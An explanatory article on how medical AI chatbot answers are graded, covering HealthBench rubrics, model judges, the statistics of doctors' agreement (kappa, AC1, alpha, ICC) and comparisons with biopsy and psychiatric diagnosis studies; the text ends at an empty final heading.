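# What clinical adjudication practice teaches about grading medical AI answers

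## What makes a medical answer right, and how are chatbot answers graded?

In clinical adjudication, experts follow a set procedure to give a final verdict on a medical question that no test has settled, such as whether a patient in a drug trial died of heart disease or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Companies that build AI chatbots now face a similar problem when they try to find out how good a model's health advice is before releasing it. They ask doctors to label sample answers as right, wrong or dangerous, or to write down what a good answer would contain, and the score they later publish can be no more reliable than those judgements.

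Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, quotes a Miami physician, Naheed Ali, on an ordinary example in which someone tells a chatbot they are tired all the time and asks which supplements help. Ali expects the chatbot to produce a neat list of iron, vitamin B12 and vitamin D. He would rather it raised thyroid problems, anaemia, sleep apnoea (breathing that stops and starts during sleep) or depression, all of which need a proper assessment. Suppose one chatbot gives the list with the usual doses, and another replies that supplements help only people who lack the nutrient and that tiredness lasting more than a few weeks is a reason to see a doctor.

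Two competent doctors could grade this pair in opposite ways. One passes the list because it answers what the person asked, the products are mostly harmless at ordinary doses, and most tired people have no serious disease. The other fails it for what it leaves out. They may also disagree about the second answer, which one finds prudent and the other finds evasive, objecting that it sends many healthy people to a busy clinic. Both doctors have their facts right, but they disagree about how likely a stranger is to be ill and how many needless appointments are acceptable to avoid missing one case of thyroid disease.

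More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health or wellness, according to an analysis of user conversations by its maker, OpenAI, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) puts the daily number above 40 million. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, by Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of those surveyed, 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A poll published the same month by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults use chatbots for health information at least monthly. KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* reports that the figure was 17%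 in 2024.

Some of these people don't see a doctor afterwards who could catch a mistake. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days because of what an AI told them, which it projects to 14 million US adults. Users' own approval can't serve as the check either. In the Pew survey, 95% of those who use chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful, and a person who asks about supplements and receives a list of them would probably call it helpful too.

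### Where a verdict can come from

Developers score a chatbot by comparing its answers with a reference standard, the usual medical term for the verdict treated as true when a test, a reader or an AI system is scored. Machine-learning researchers tend to call it "ground truth", which makes it sound firmer than it often is. The verdict can come from a fact established later, a written guideline or expert opinion.

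A later fact, such as a biopsy result or a post-mortem that shows why the patient died, is the best of these where one exists. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes how the InclusionMed Collaboration, a group that audits and tests medical AI, built one of its own tests this way. The group took 312 published hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, withheld the final diagnosis and asked each model to name it. An answer earns full marks only if the main diagnosis is correct and the reasoning contains no unsupported diagnostic claims. But a pathologist still has to interpret a biopsy. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists interpreting breast biopsies reached only 75.3% concordance.

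Written guidance works as a grading standard when it covers the question. PubHealthBench, for instance, tests what models know of the UK government's public health information. The InclusionMed Collaboration tried it on eight current models, then left it out of its index because the scores were too close to the maximum to be of further use. This suggests that the leading models' errors no longer come from failing to recall official advice.

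Most of what people ask chatbots falls outside both. The company running the chatbot sees only the conversation, so it seldom learns what happened to the patient. Often the person typing is not the patient either. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about somebody else's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*. The outcomes companies do learn about are a skewed sample, because people don't sue over advice that happened to do no harm. Tanatarova describes two lawsuits against OpenAI from 2026. In one, a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) nearly killed him. The other was brought by the family of a woman with epilepsy who died after tapering off her medication.

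Even a known outcome would not always show whether the answer was good. If the tired person turns out to be healthy, the supplement list worked out by luck, which doesn't make it a good answer. A grader has to judge whether the answer was sensible given what the chatbot could have known when it replied.

Guidelines also fail because they address a patient with a known age, history and blood count, while the question in Ali's example is seven words long. A guideline on thyroid disease can cover which blood test to order, but not whether a chatbot should mention the thyroid to someone who asked about vitamins, or how early in the answer. Borgohain and Mariathas mention other researchers' proposal to build tests on dated, versioned clinical guidelines, on the ground that relying on expert opinion may amplify disagreement. That seems right for a question about a drug dose, but it would help little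 with the tired patient's question, because only a doctor's opinion can grade the answer.

### Labels that agree and are wrong

Reliability is how consistently different graders give the same case the same verdict. Validity is whether the verdict is correct about what it is supposed to measure. Graders can agree on a wrong verdict, so high reliability does not prove validity.

Suppose a developer collects 100 conversations in which people over 60 complain of tiredness, and the chatbot suggests iron tablets every time. Two doctors, working independently, are instructed to check whether each answer contains anything harmful. Both write "not harmful" all 100 times, since iron at an ordinary dose harms hardly anyone. Now suppose a year of follow-up shows that three of these people were short of iron because a bowel tumour was bleeding, and that the tablets improved their blood counts just enough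 to delay the diagnosis. The doctors agreed on those three answers, but their labels were wrong. More doctors following the same instructions would not have helped, because they too would have checked only what the answers contained and missed what they lacked.

Disagreement is more informative in one respect. When two doctors give opposite verdicts on the same answer, either one of them is mistaken or the question as put has no single right answer, so the developer knows to examine that question and answer. Detecting disagreement requires only a second grader, whereas testing validity requires patients and time. Borgohain and Mariathas apply the same caution to a panel of language models whose ratings agreed with clinicians' ratings slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another. They think the panel's higher agreement probably reflects greater self-consistency rather than better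 judgement.

### From a conversation to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows how developers turn medical opinion into a score. It starts with 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. These cover seven themes, including emergency referrals, global health and "context-seeking" (whether the model asks for information it lacks). The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation.

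According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the benchmark. Before any grading started, they wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing requirements that an answer either meets or fails. The rubrics contain 48,562 of these criteria, or nearly ten per conversation, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a rubric can reward useful advice and penalise bad advice.

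A second language model then does the marking. This model judge (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the original design) takes the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides "met" or "not met". The reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most it could have earned, and the benchmark score is the average over all conversations. Here is how that might go for the tired patient, with a made-up rubric:

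| Criterion | Points | Supplement list | Advice to see a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that lasting tiredness needs a medical assessment | +8 | not met | met |
| Mentions a cause other than diet | +5 | not met | met |
| Names a nutrient whose lack causes tiredness | +2 | met | not met |
| Recommends iron without a blood test | −6 | met | not met |
| **Score (out of 15)** | | **−4, or −27%** | **13, or 87%** |

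The other doctor from the opening example might have written a shorter rubric, with 8 points for naming suitable supplements and 4 for telling the person to see a doctor if the tiredness lasts. Under that rubric, the list of supplements would score 67% and the advice to see a doctor 33%. The scores change even though the replies are the same and the judge applies both rubrics correctly, because the reference standard is the rubric, which reflects one doctor's view of what matters and how much.

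Doctors also label some answers directly, but they do this to check the judge. Borgohain and Mariathas re-analysed this part of HealthBench. They define a case as one conversation, one reply and one criterion. Across 29,511 cases, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met". These verdicts cover just 34 criteria, known as the consensus criteria. A panel of three language models sorted the wording of these criteria and classed 70.3% as "normative" rather than factual or procedural, though the models agreed only moderately with one another. Exactly two doctors gave a verdict in 94.1% of cases. Doctors disagreed in 22.5% of all cases, usually in a one-to-one tie that left no majority verdict. No doctor saw the same case twice, so the data cannot show how often doctors would contradict their own verdicts.

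A model's score depends heavily on the grading criteria. OpenAI published results for GPT-5, its main model of 2025, on the full benchmark, on a harder subset of 1,000 conversations and on a set restricted to criteria that at least two physicians had validated. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 scored 67.2%, 46.2% and 95.7%, while the older GPT-4o scored 32.0%, 0.0% and 88.7%. The two models are 35 points apart on the full benchmark but only 7 points apart on the validated criteria, so most of the measured progress seems to lie in criteria outside the validated set. That progress may be real, but it rests on less agreement about what a good answer is.

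The choice of judge also seems to affect scores. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical language models that outsiders can audit, reports running one of OpenAI's open models through HealthBench with a different judge, Google's Gemma. The model scored 6.9 points above OpenAI's published figure on the full benchmark and 11.6 points above on the hard subset, but 6.4 points below on the consensus criteria. Other settings may account for part of the gap, but differences of that size could reorder a ranking, and the MeditronFO team chose not to compare its scores with published ones.

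An average also hides the answers that matter most. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that HealthBench performance falls by a third in worst cases, and that models whose average had doubled within a year were still unreliable in emergencies. Such scores still influence public discussion. In June 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in free ChatGPT, now performed comparably to its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

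The InclusionMed Collaboration ran HealthBench on the same eight models as PubHealthBench and dropped it because it did not separate them well enough. *InclusionMed* instead uses HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of 525 cases in which a clinician consults the chatbot about work. Physicians again wrote a rubric for each case. The score is adjusted for length because the length of a reply can sway automated grading. The collaboration had each model answer every case eight times. Among the ten models that ranked highest overall, scores on safety and ethics tasks ran from 21.0 to 62.5 out of 100, the widest spread of any category of expertise. But the people asking are professionals, who can recognise a bad answer more easily than a patient can. Without HealthBench, the collaboration's index has no test designed mainly around patients and the public.

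### Four practices from clinical medicine

Long before chatbots existed, doctors had to give verdicts without decisive facts, and four of the practices they developed bear on the labels described above. In clinical trials, an endpoint committee of experts who are not treating the patients decides whether each reported event, such as a heart attack, meets a written definition. In blinded double reading, two readers judge every case without seeing each other's verdict, and a third often settles their disagreements, a step called arbitration. In structured panels, a group of experts rates under fixed rules. Delphi panelists rate anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the ratings between rounds. In the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, experts rate a medical action from 1 to 9 by whether its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. In agreement studies, several doctors judge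 the same cases, and researchers measure how often their verdicts match, correcting for matches expected by chance.

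## How is agreement between doctors measured, and how high is it?

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two graders give the same verdict. Every study of graders should report it, but it can be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two doctors grade chatbot answers without reading them, each marking nine out of ten "acceptable" at random. They will agree on about 82% of the answers, 81% that both marked "acceptable" and 1% that neither did. For this reason, Banerjee (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, calls it "clearly inadequate" to stop at the percentage.

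Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, takes out the matches that chance would produce:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of cases on which the graders agreed. Pe is the share on which they would have agreed if each had assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions. If one doctor passes a share *a* of the answers and the other a share *b*, then Pe = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). For the doctors who don't read the answers, Po and Pe are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. Cohen's kappa suits two graders who both label every case using unordered categories.

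Kappa is easier to understand in terms of disagreement, according to *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025). In its hypothetical example, two obstetricians label 20 recordings of babies' heart rates as normal or abnormal and differ on three. They disagree on 15% of the recordings, compared with about 48% expected by chance. Their disagreement rate is 0.31 times the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 0.31, or 0.69.

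### Why two coefficients can disagree about the same doctors

HealthBench supplies realistic numbers for a fuller example, since its doctors split on 22.5% of cases and 77% of their verdicts were passes. Suppose two doctors with those rates grade the same 400 answers:

| | Doctor B passes | Doctor B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A passes** | 263 | 45 | 308 |
| **Doctor A fails** | 45 | 47 | 92 |
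| **Total** | 308 | 92 | 400 |

The two doctors agree on 310 of the 400 answers, or 77.5%. Chance agreement is 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23, or about 0.65, so kappa is about 0.36.

Gwet's AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. With two categories and an average pass rate *p*:

AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Pe = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Here Pe is 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.35, and AC1 is about 0.65. (With more categories, Pe is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all of them, divided by one less than the number of categories.) AC1 is based on the idea that doctors guess on only some cases, and that a guess matches the other doctor's verdict half the time. Gwet estimates the share of guesses from how evenly the verdicts split, as 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when half the answers pass and 0 when all do. In the example that share is 71%, but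 the table contains no evidence that the doctors guessed at all.

When both doctors pass the same share of answers, the levels of chance agreement assumed by kappa and AC1 add up to 1, so one rises as the other falls. At a pass rate of 50%, both levels are 0.5, and doctors who agree on 77.5% of answers get 0.55 on either coefficient. At a pass rate of 77%, the same 77.5% agreement gives a kappa of 0.36 and an AC1 of 0.65. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of methods, warns that high percentage agreement can go with a very low kappa when a condition is very rare or very common.

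This isn't obviously a defect of kappa, though statisticians often treat it as one. Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish agreement, which is how close the verdicts are, from reliability in a stricter sense, which is how well the verdicts distinguish cases within a particular population.

Vanbelle and colleagues count kappa among the measures of reliability in this sense, and the table shows why its low value is informative. Doctor B agrees with 85% of Doctor A's passes but only 51% of Doctor A's fails. For a developer who wants to find the bad answers, the 51% matters more than the overall agreement of 77.5%.

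AC1 can be high even when two doctors never agree that an answer should fail. Suppose each doctor fails 20 of the 400 answers and they never fail the same one. They agree on 90% of the answers, and AC1 is 0.89, but kappa is −0.05. Neither statistic alone shows both the high overall agreement and the complete lack of agreement on fails. Readers can calculate both statistics, and the separate agreement rates for passes and fails, from the full table.

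AC1 is most useful as a second figure when verdicts are very lopsided. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) chose it for that reason in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which compared a model judge's scores for chatbot answers with those of three radiologists. Raw agreement was 88.8% to 89.9% and AC1 was 0.882 to 0.893, so correcting for chance lowered the figure by less than one percentage point. Kappa on the same scores would probably have been much lower.

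### Ordered scales, changing graders and numerical scores

Many medical labels fall on an ordered scale, such as harm from none to severe. For these labels, weighted kappa penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the weighted sum of observed disagreements to the weighted sum expected by chance. With linear weights, a two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step one, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much.

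The choice of weights can change kappa substantially. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, report the diagnoses of two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who reviewed the records of 149 Winnipeg patients. Each neurologist classified the patients as having certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed exactly on 64 patients, were one category apart on another 64 and were further apart on 21. Kappa calculated from these diagnoses is 0.21 without weights, 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights. A developer who chooses the weights after seeing the labels can therefore more than double kappa.

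Krippendorff's alpha suits large labelling projects, in which each case goes to whichever doctors are free. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of graders, with missing labels and with ordered or numerical scales. In the 400-answer example it differs from kappa by less than 0.001, so it also falls when one verdict dominates. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, count this as an advantage because it emphasises rare findings. They had radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays. Alpha between single readers was 0.51 for fractures and for enlarged hearts, but only 0.18 for nodules. Even findings with an alpha of about 0.3 had raw agreement above 70%.

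For numerical ratings, such as a quality score from 1 to 9, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance from graders and error)

If one doctor is consistently a point stricter than another, some versions of the ICC count the difference as error and others ignore it, so a study should state which version it used. The ICC also depends on how varied the cases are. If the variance from graders and error is 1, a test set with a variance of 1 between answers gives an ICC of 0.5. The same doctors grading a more uniform set, with a variance of 0.25 between answers, would get an ICC of 0.2. Landis and Koch describe kappa as directly analogous to the ICC, which helps explain why a shortage of bad answers lowers both.

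With more than two graders, "percent agreement" can mean how often all of them agree, how often a majority agrees, or the average agreement over every possible pair. The average over pairs is the most common choice, according to Vanbelle and colleagues.

### What more graders add

Averaging several doctors' ratings cancels out part of their individual error. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of an average of *k* graders when a single grader has reliability *r*:

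*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Borgohain and Mariathas quote an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians who rated model answers. If that is the reliability of one grader, averaging the scores of two graders raises it to 0.60, three to 0.69 and five to 0.79. Reaching 0.90 would take twelve graders. If the total variance in one grader's scores is 1, real differences between cases account for 0.43 and error for 0.57. Averaging three graders cuts the error variance to a third, or 0.19, so the reliability becomes 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.19), or 0.69.

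The formula holds only if the graders are equally reliable, rate the same quality and make independent errors. Doctors who share a specialty and a set of instructions may well make the same mistakes. The formula counts these shared mistakes as real differences between cases, which raises the calculated reliability.

The formula also assumes that readings are averaged, but many projects take a majority vote. In the X-ray study, Duggan and colleagues compared the majority verdicts of two separate three-radiologist panels, which allows a rough check. For enlarged hearts, the formula predicts that a single-reader alpha of 0.51 should rise to 0.76, but the panels reached 0.66. For fluid in the lungs, it predicts a rise from 0.23 to 0.47, but the panels reached 0.30. Agreement between the panels was lower than predicted for all six findings, probably in part because a majority vote counts a two-to-one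 split the same as a unanimous verdict.

### Breast biopsies, read by others and read again

The 75.3% concordance among pathologists that Borgohain and Mariathas cite comes from a test of 115 pathologists in eight US states. Each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, with one slide per case and no chance to ask for a second opinion. Three experts set the reference diagnoses. They first read every slide separately, all agreed on 75% of the cases, and settled the rest by discussion.

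At least nine months later, 49 pathologists read the same slides again, so each doctor's two readings could be compared. The table gives the results for the four diagnoses. Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) means abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with the expert panel | Same pathologist, two readings | Two different pathologists |
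|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% | 43% |
| DCIS | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% | 89% |

For atypia, pathologists agreed with their own earlier readings only slightly more often than with a colleague's, so most of the disagreement on these slides would remain even if every pathologist had the same training and standards. The pathologists could partly tell which of their readings were likely to differ from the panel's. They matched the panel on 82% of the readings for which they wanted no second opinion, and on 63% of those for which they did.

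The headline figure depends heavily on the choice of slides. Atypia made up 30% of the test set but only 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. After researchers reweighted the results to the normal mix of cases, the panel's diagnosis would have confirmed 92.3% of readings, according to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*. The improvement comes from the easy cases, and the panel would have confirmed only about 38% of pathologists' atypia diagnoses.

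Pathologists seem to have agreed about biopsies clearly better than doctors agreed about chatbot answers in HealthBench. The raw agreement rates were similar, at 75.3% and 77.5%, but chance matches are much rarer with four diagnoses than with pass and fail. If the pathologists used the four diagnoses in about the same proportions as the panel, chance agreement was roughly 28% and kappa roughly 0.66, against 0.36 in the worked example. Some of that gap, though probably not all of it, arises because a panel's verdict is easier to match than another individual's.

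### Depression, diagnosed in two separate interviews

The best-known example of low agreement comes from psychiatry. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, it tested the draft criteria at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a kappa of 0.28 for major depression in adults, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.35. Kappa was zero for a proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression, 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, and 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia.

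Many of the patients had several disorders at once. One clinician might list depression, anxiety and PTSD, while another might decide that PTSD accounted for all the symptoms. That would make agreement high on PTSD and low on depression. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the results, adds that the criteria for major depression cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment.

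Agreement also varied widely between centres. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, although both used the same criteria. A single published kappa for a diagnosis is therefore weak evidence of how well clinicians at another hospital will agree.

Agreement depends as much on the design of the trials as on the diagnosis. A patient may describe their symptoms differently on a different day, so two interviews can lead to different diagnoses even if both clinicians apply the criteria perfectly. Most reliability studies in medicine instead give all the raters the same material, and according to Psychiatric News, this tends to produce higher scores. For example, *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* reports a kappa of 0.84 for major depression when a second rater scored videotapes of a sample of structured interviews. The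 structured questions and the choice of participants may also have raised agreement.

Doctors who grade a chatbot's answer all read the same text, just as the second rater watched the same tape. The 0.28 is therefore a poor justification for low agreement on chatbot answers, because much of what lowered it cannot happen when all raters see the same material. The biopsy study is a fairer comparison, since its pathologists also looked at identical slides.

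### Words for kappa

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They offered the scale to help discuss their multiple sclerosis example and called its divisions "clearly arbitrary". *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* found that most studies use the scale.

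The DSM-5 researchers used a more generous scale, on which 0.40 to 0.59 is "good" and 0.20 to 0.39 is "questionable". Before the results came out, members of the team had argued that values between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable because much of medicine does no better. Psychiatrists who had run the DSM-III trial, which found an overall kappa of 0.66 in separate interviews, objected that other specialists call values between 0.2 and 0.4 poor. The two sides disagreed about how to label the same numbers, which statistics could not settle.

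A verbal label also doesn't show which coefficient was used. The doctors in the worked example have "fair" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1, so a developer could get a better label by changing the formula. Shin and colleagues apply a similar scale to AC1, on which their results count as "very good". Labels also leave out the margin of error. At one DSM-5 centre, the coefficient for depression was 0.42, which counted as "good", but the confidence interval ran from 0.26 to 0.55. Gwet proposes giving a label only if the coefficient reaches that level with 95% confidence, and *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices* adopts this rule.

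*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, points out that how much agreement is enough depends on what the verdicts are for. A kappa of 0.36 may be adequate for comparing two chatbots' average scores over thousands of answers, because individual doctors' random errors largely cancel out. It is far too low to rely on one doctor to decide whether a particular answer is dangerous, because in the worked example a second doctor would pass about half of the answers the first doctor failed.

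## Why do doctors disagree about chatbot answers?

Doctors split on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated from the 60,896 verdicts that little of this disagreement comes from some doctors being too strict or some criteria being too vague to apply.

They began with the variance of the verdicts, which would be zero if every doctor wrote "met" every time. Their statistical model divides it into three parts:

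| Source | Share of variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some doctors pass more answers than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are easier to meet than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else |

The remainder includes real differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement, because the model has no term for the individual answer. The split rate gives a rough way to separate the two. Two matching verdicts have a variance of 0 and two opposite verdicts have a variance of 0.5, so a split rate of 22.5% gives an average variance of about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so roughly 60% of it is disagreement about the same answer and criterion, and about a fifth comes from real differences between answers.

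### Bad graders and vague criteria

Removing outlying graders would barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Doctors who graded within their own specialty gave much the same verdicts as those who didn't, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases they graded.

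The 2.4% is consistent with doctors thinking differently. One doctor may be strict about emergencies and relaxed about drug doses, while another is the reverse. They would pass the same share of answers overall and still disagree often, so a list of strict and lenient graders would not reveal the difference. Borgohain and Mariathas call this kind of disagreement "pattern noise", a term they take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors.

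Most of the disagreements would remain even if a developer rewrote the most disputed criteria until doctors split on them no more often than on the rest. The criteria account for 15.8% of the variance, but that figure mostly reflects how hard each criterion is to meet, and doctors can agree that an answer fails a hard one. When the researchers modelled disagreement itself, which criterion the doctors were grading explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

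This result covers only HealthBench's consensus criteria, which are general. Some of the criteria written for a single conversation contain plain mistakes. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan, reports one rubric that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication, and another that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Such errors distort scores even when every doctor applies the criteria identically.

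Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases doctors would disagree on. Their best model used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one case that split the doctors and one that was unanimous, it identified the split case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used the full text did no better than guessing. A developer therefore can't save money by sending only the cases likely to cause disagreement to a second doctor, because nobody yet knows how to recognise them reliably beforehand.

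### Middling answers and missing context

Two features of a case did correlate with disagreement. One is the quality of the answer, measured by its average pass rate. Doctors split on 38.5% of cases where that rate was below 50%, but on only 1.9% where it was above 94%. The fitted curve is an upside-down U, so Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that doctors agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between.

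Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because doctors can't disagree much about an answer that nearly all of them pass. When the researchers excluded each case's own verdicts from its quality score, the pattern remained but explained only 3.0% of the variation in disagreement. The pattern is also better supported for good answers than for bad ones, since doctors still often disagreed about answers in the lowest-quality group.

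*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes these middling answers more concretely. Answers with low agreement among graders were often broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, who should not take a drug or when to go back to the doctor. One grader gives credit for what the answer implies, while another wants it stated.

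The other feature linked to disagreement is missing context. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved, and Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases. Doctors disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those where the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer, and 28.0% of those where the question was ambiguous or lacked information.

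Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no difference to how much doctors disagreed, probably because doctors who know the evidence is unsettled can still agree that an answer should admit it. When the patient's age or other symptoms are missing, doctors have to fill them in themselves and may imagine different patients. But the published comparison doesn't appear to account for how the criteria differed, so some of the difference in disagreement may come from what the doctors had to check. The uncertainty labels explained only 3.4% of the variation.

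Adding the missing details to every question would make the labels more consistent, but it would also make the test easier and less realistic. Real people leave details out, and part of HealthBench tests whether the chatbot asks for them. That theme, context-seeking, had the highest split rate, at 30.0%, compared with 25.8% for emergency referrals. It may be better to leave the question unchanged and state in the criterion what a good answer should do about the missing detail.

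Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Some of it may arise because the same doctor would grade the same answer differently a second time, which the HealthBench data can't show. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this might account for 20% to 40% of the unexplained disagreement, but they extrapolate from the pathologists' repeat readings of atypia, a very different task from grading text. Most cases also had only two graders, too few to distinguish an answer that doctors are widely split on from one that only one doctor in twenty would fail.

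### Agreement in other datasets

Four other projects published in 2026 measured how often doctors agree about AI answers, though the doctors' tasks differed. In the Japanese project, two physicians checked each chatbot answer against criteria adapted to the conversation. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared items before any discussion, with a kappa of 0.51. Raw agreement was slightly lower than in HealthBench, but kappa was clearly higher because the Japanese doctors' verdicts split almost evenly between "met" and "not met". The doctors were also reviewing the criteria as they graded, which may have affected how they applied them.

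Zheng and colleagues compared two separate groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts, with 30 criteria for each case. One group had 90 doctors, mostly residents, and the 45 doctors in the other were more senior. The study measured agreement with Macro-F1, which averages how well the groups matched on "met" and on "not met", and the mean across 11 chatbots was 0.772. Because both groups marked about half the criteria as met, that score corresponds to raw agreement of about 77% and a kappa of about 0.54.

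In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians in Germany marked short answers to 200 medical flashcard questions as correct or incorrect, with the flashcard's own answer in view. They could also abstain, and the agreement figures exclude abstentions. Average kappa was 0.61, the highest of the four projects that used two-way verdicts. The same physicians barely agreed on how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.21, but they had no reference to compare difficulty against.

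*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes a suite of 37 medical tests for language models. To check the automated scoring, 20 clinicians rated 56 outputs (31 clinical notes and 25 answers to patients' questions) from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity. Agreement between clinicians, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.43.

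| Study | What doctors judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | General criteria, met or not met | 77.5% | kappa about 0.36 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Criteria for each conversation, met or not met | 75.6% | kappa 0.51 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Criteria for each case, met or not met | about 77% | kappa about 0.54 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Short answers, correct or incorrect | 84.1% | kappa 0.61 |
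| *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* | Notes and answers, scored 1 to 5 | not given | ICC 0.43 |

The preprint *MedHELM* (2025) rescaled each clinician's scores so that general strictness would not count as disagreement, then calculated its ICC of 0.43 as the reliability of an average of two clinicians. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of one clinician would be only about 0.27. Reaching 0.90 would therefore take about 24 graders, rather than the twelve needed if 0.43 were the reliability of one clinician. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast the 0.43 with their own 2.4%, but the 0.43 measures how far clinicians agree, while the 2.4% measures how much they differ in leniency.

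The Japanese and Chinese results suggest that doctors find criteria tailored to a case easier to apply than general ones. Agreement in HealthBench, measured by Macro-F1, ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, below the averages in both of those projects. This is only a hint, because the countries, doctors and chatbots also differed. Even with the same criteria, Macro-F1 in the Chinese study was 0.837 for answers by DeepSeek V3.2 but 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5, so a developer can't assume that doctors will agree about a new model as often as they did about the last one.

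Agreement can be much higher. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports an average kappa of 0.88 for 5,213 responses based on 50 hospital records. The raters probably had more information to check each response against than a stranger's question would have given them.

Measuring whether doctors agree that an answer meets a criterion also misses disagreement about which criteria to use. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared rankings of the same AI outputs under rubrics written by different clinicians. The median rank correlation (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across experiments. Ignoring ties, this means two clinicians' rubrics put a pair of outputs in the same order about 69% to 79% of the time.

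### Whether to remove disagreement or keep it

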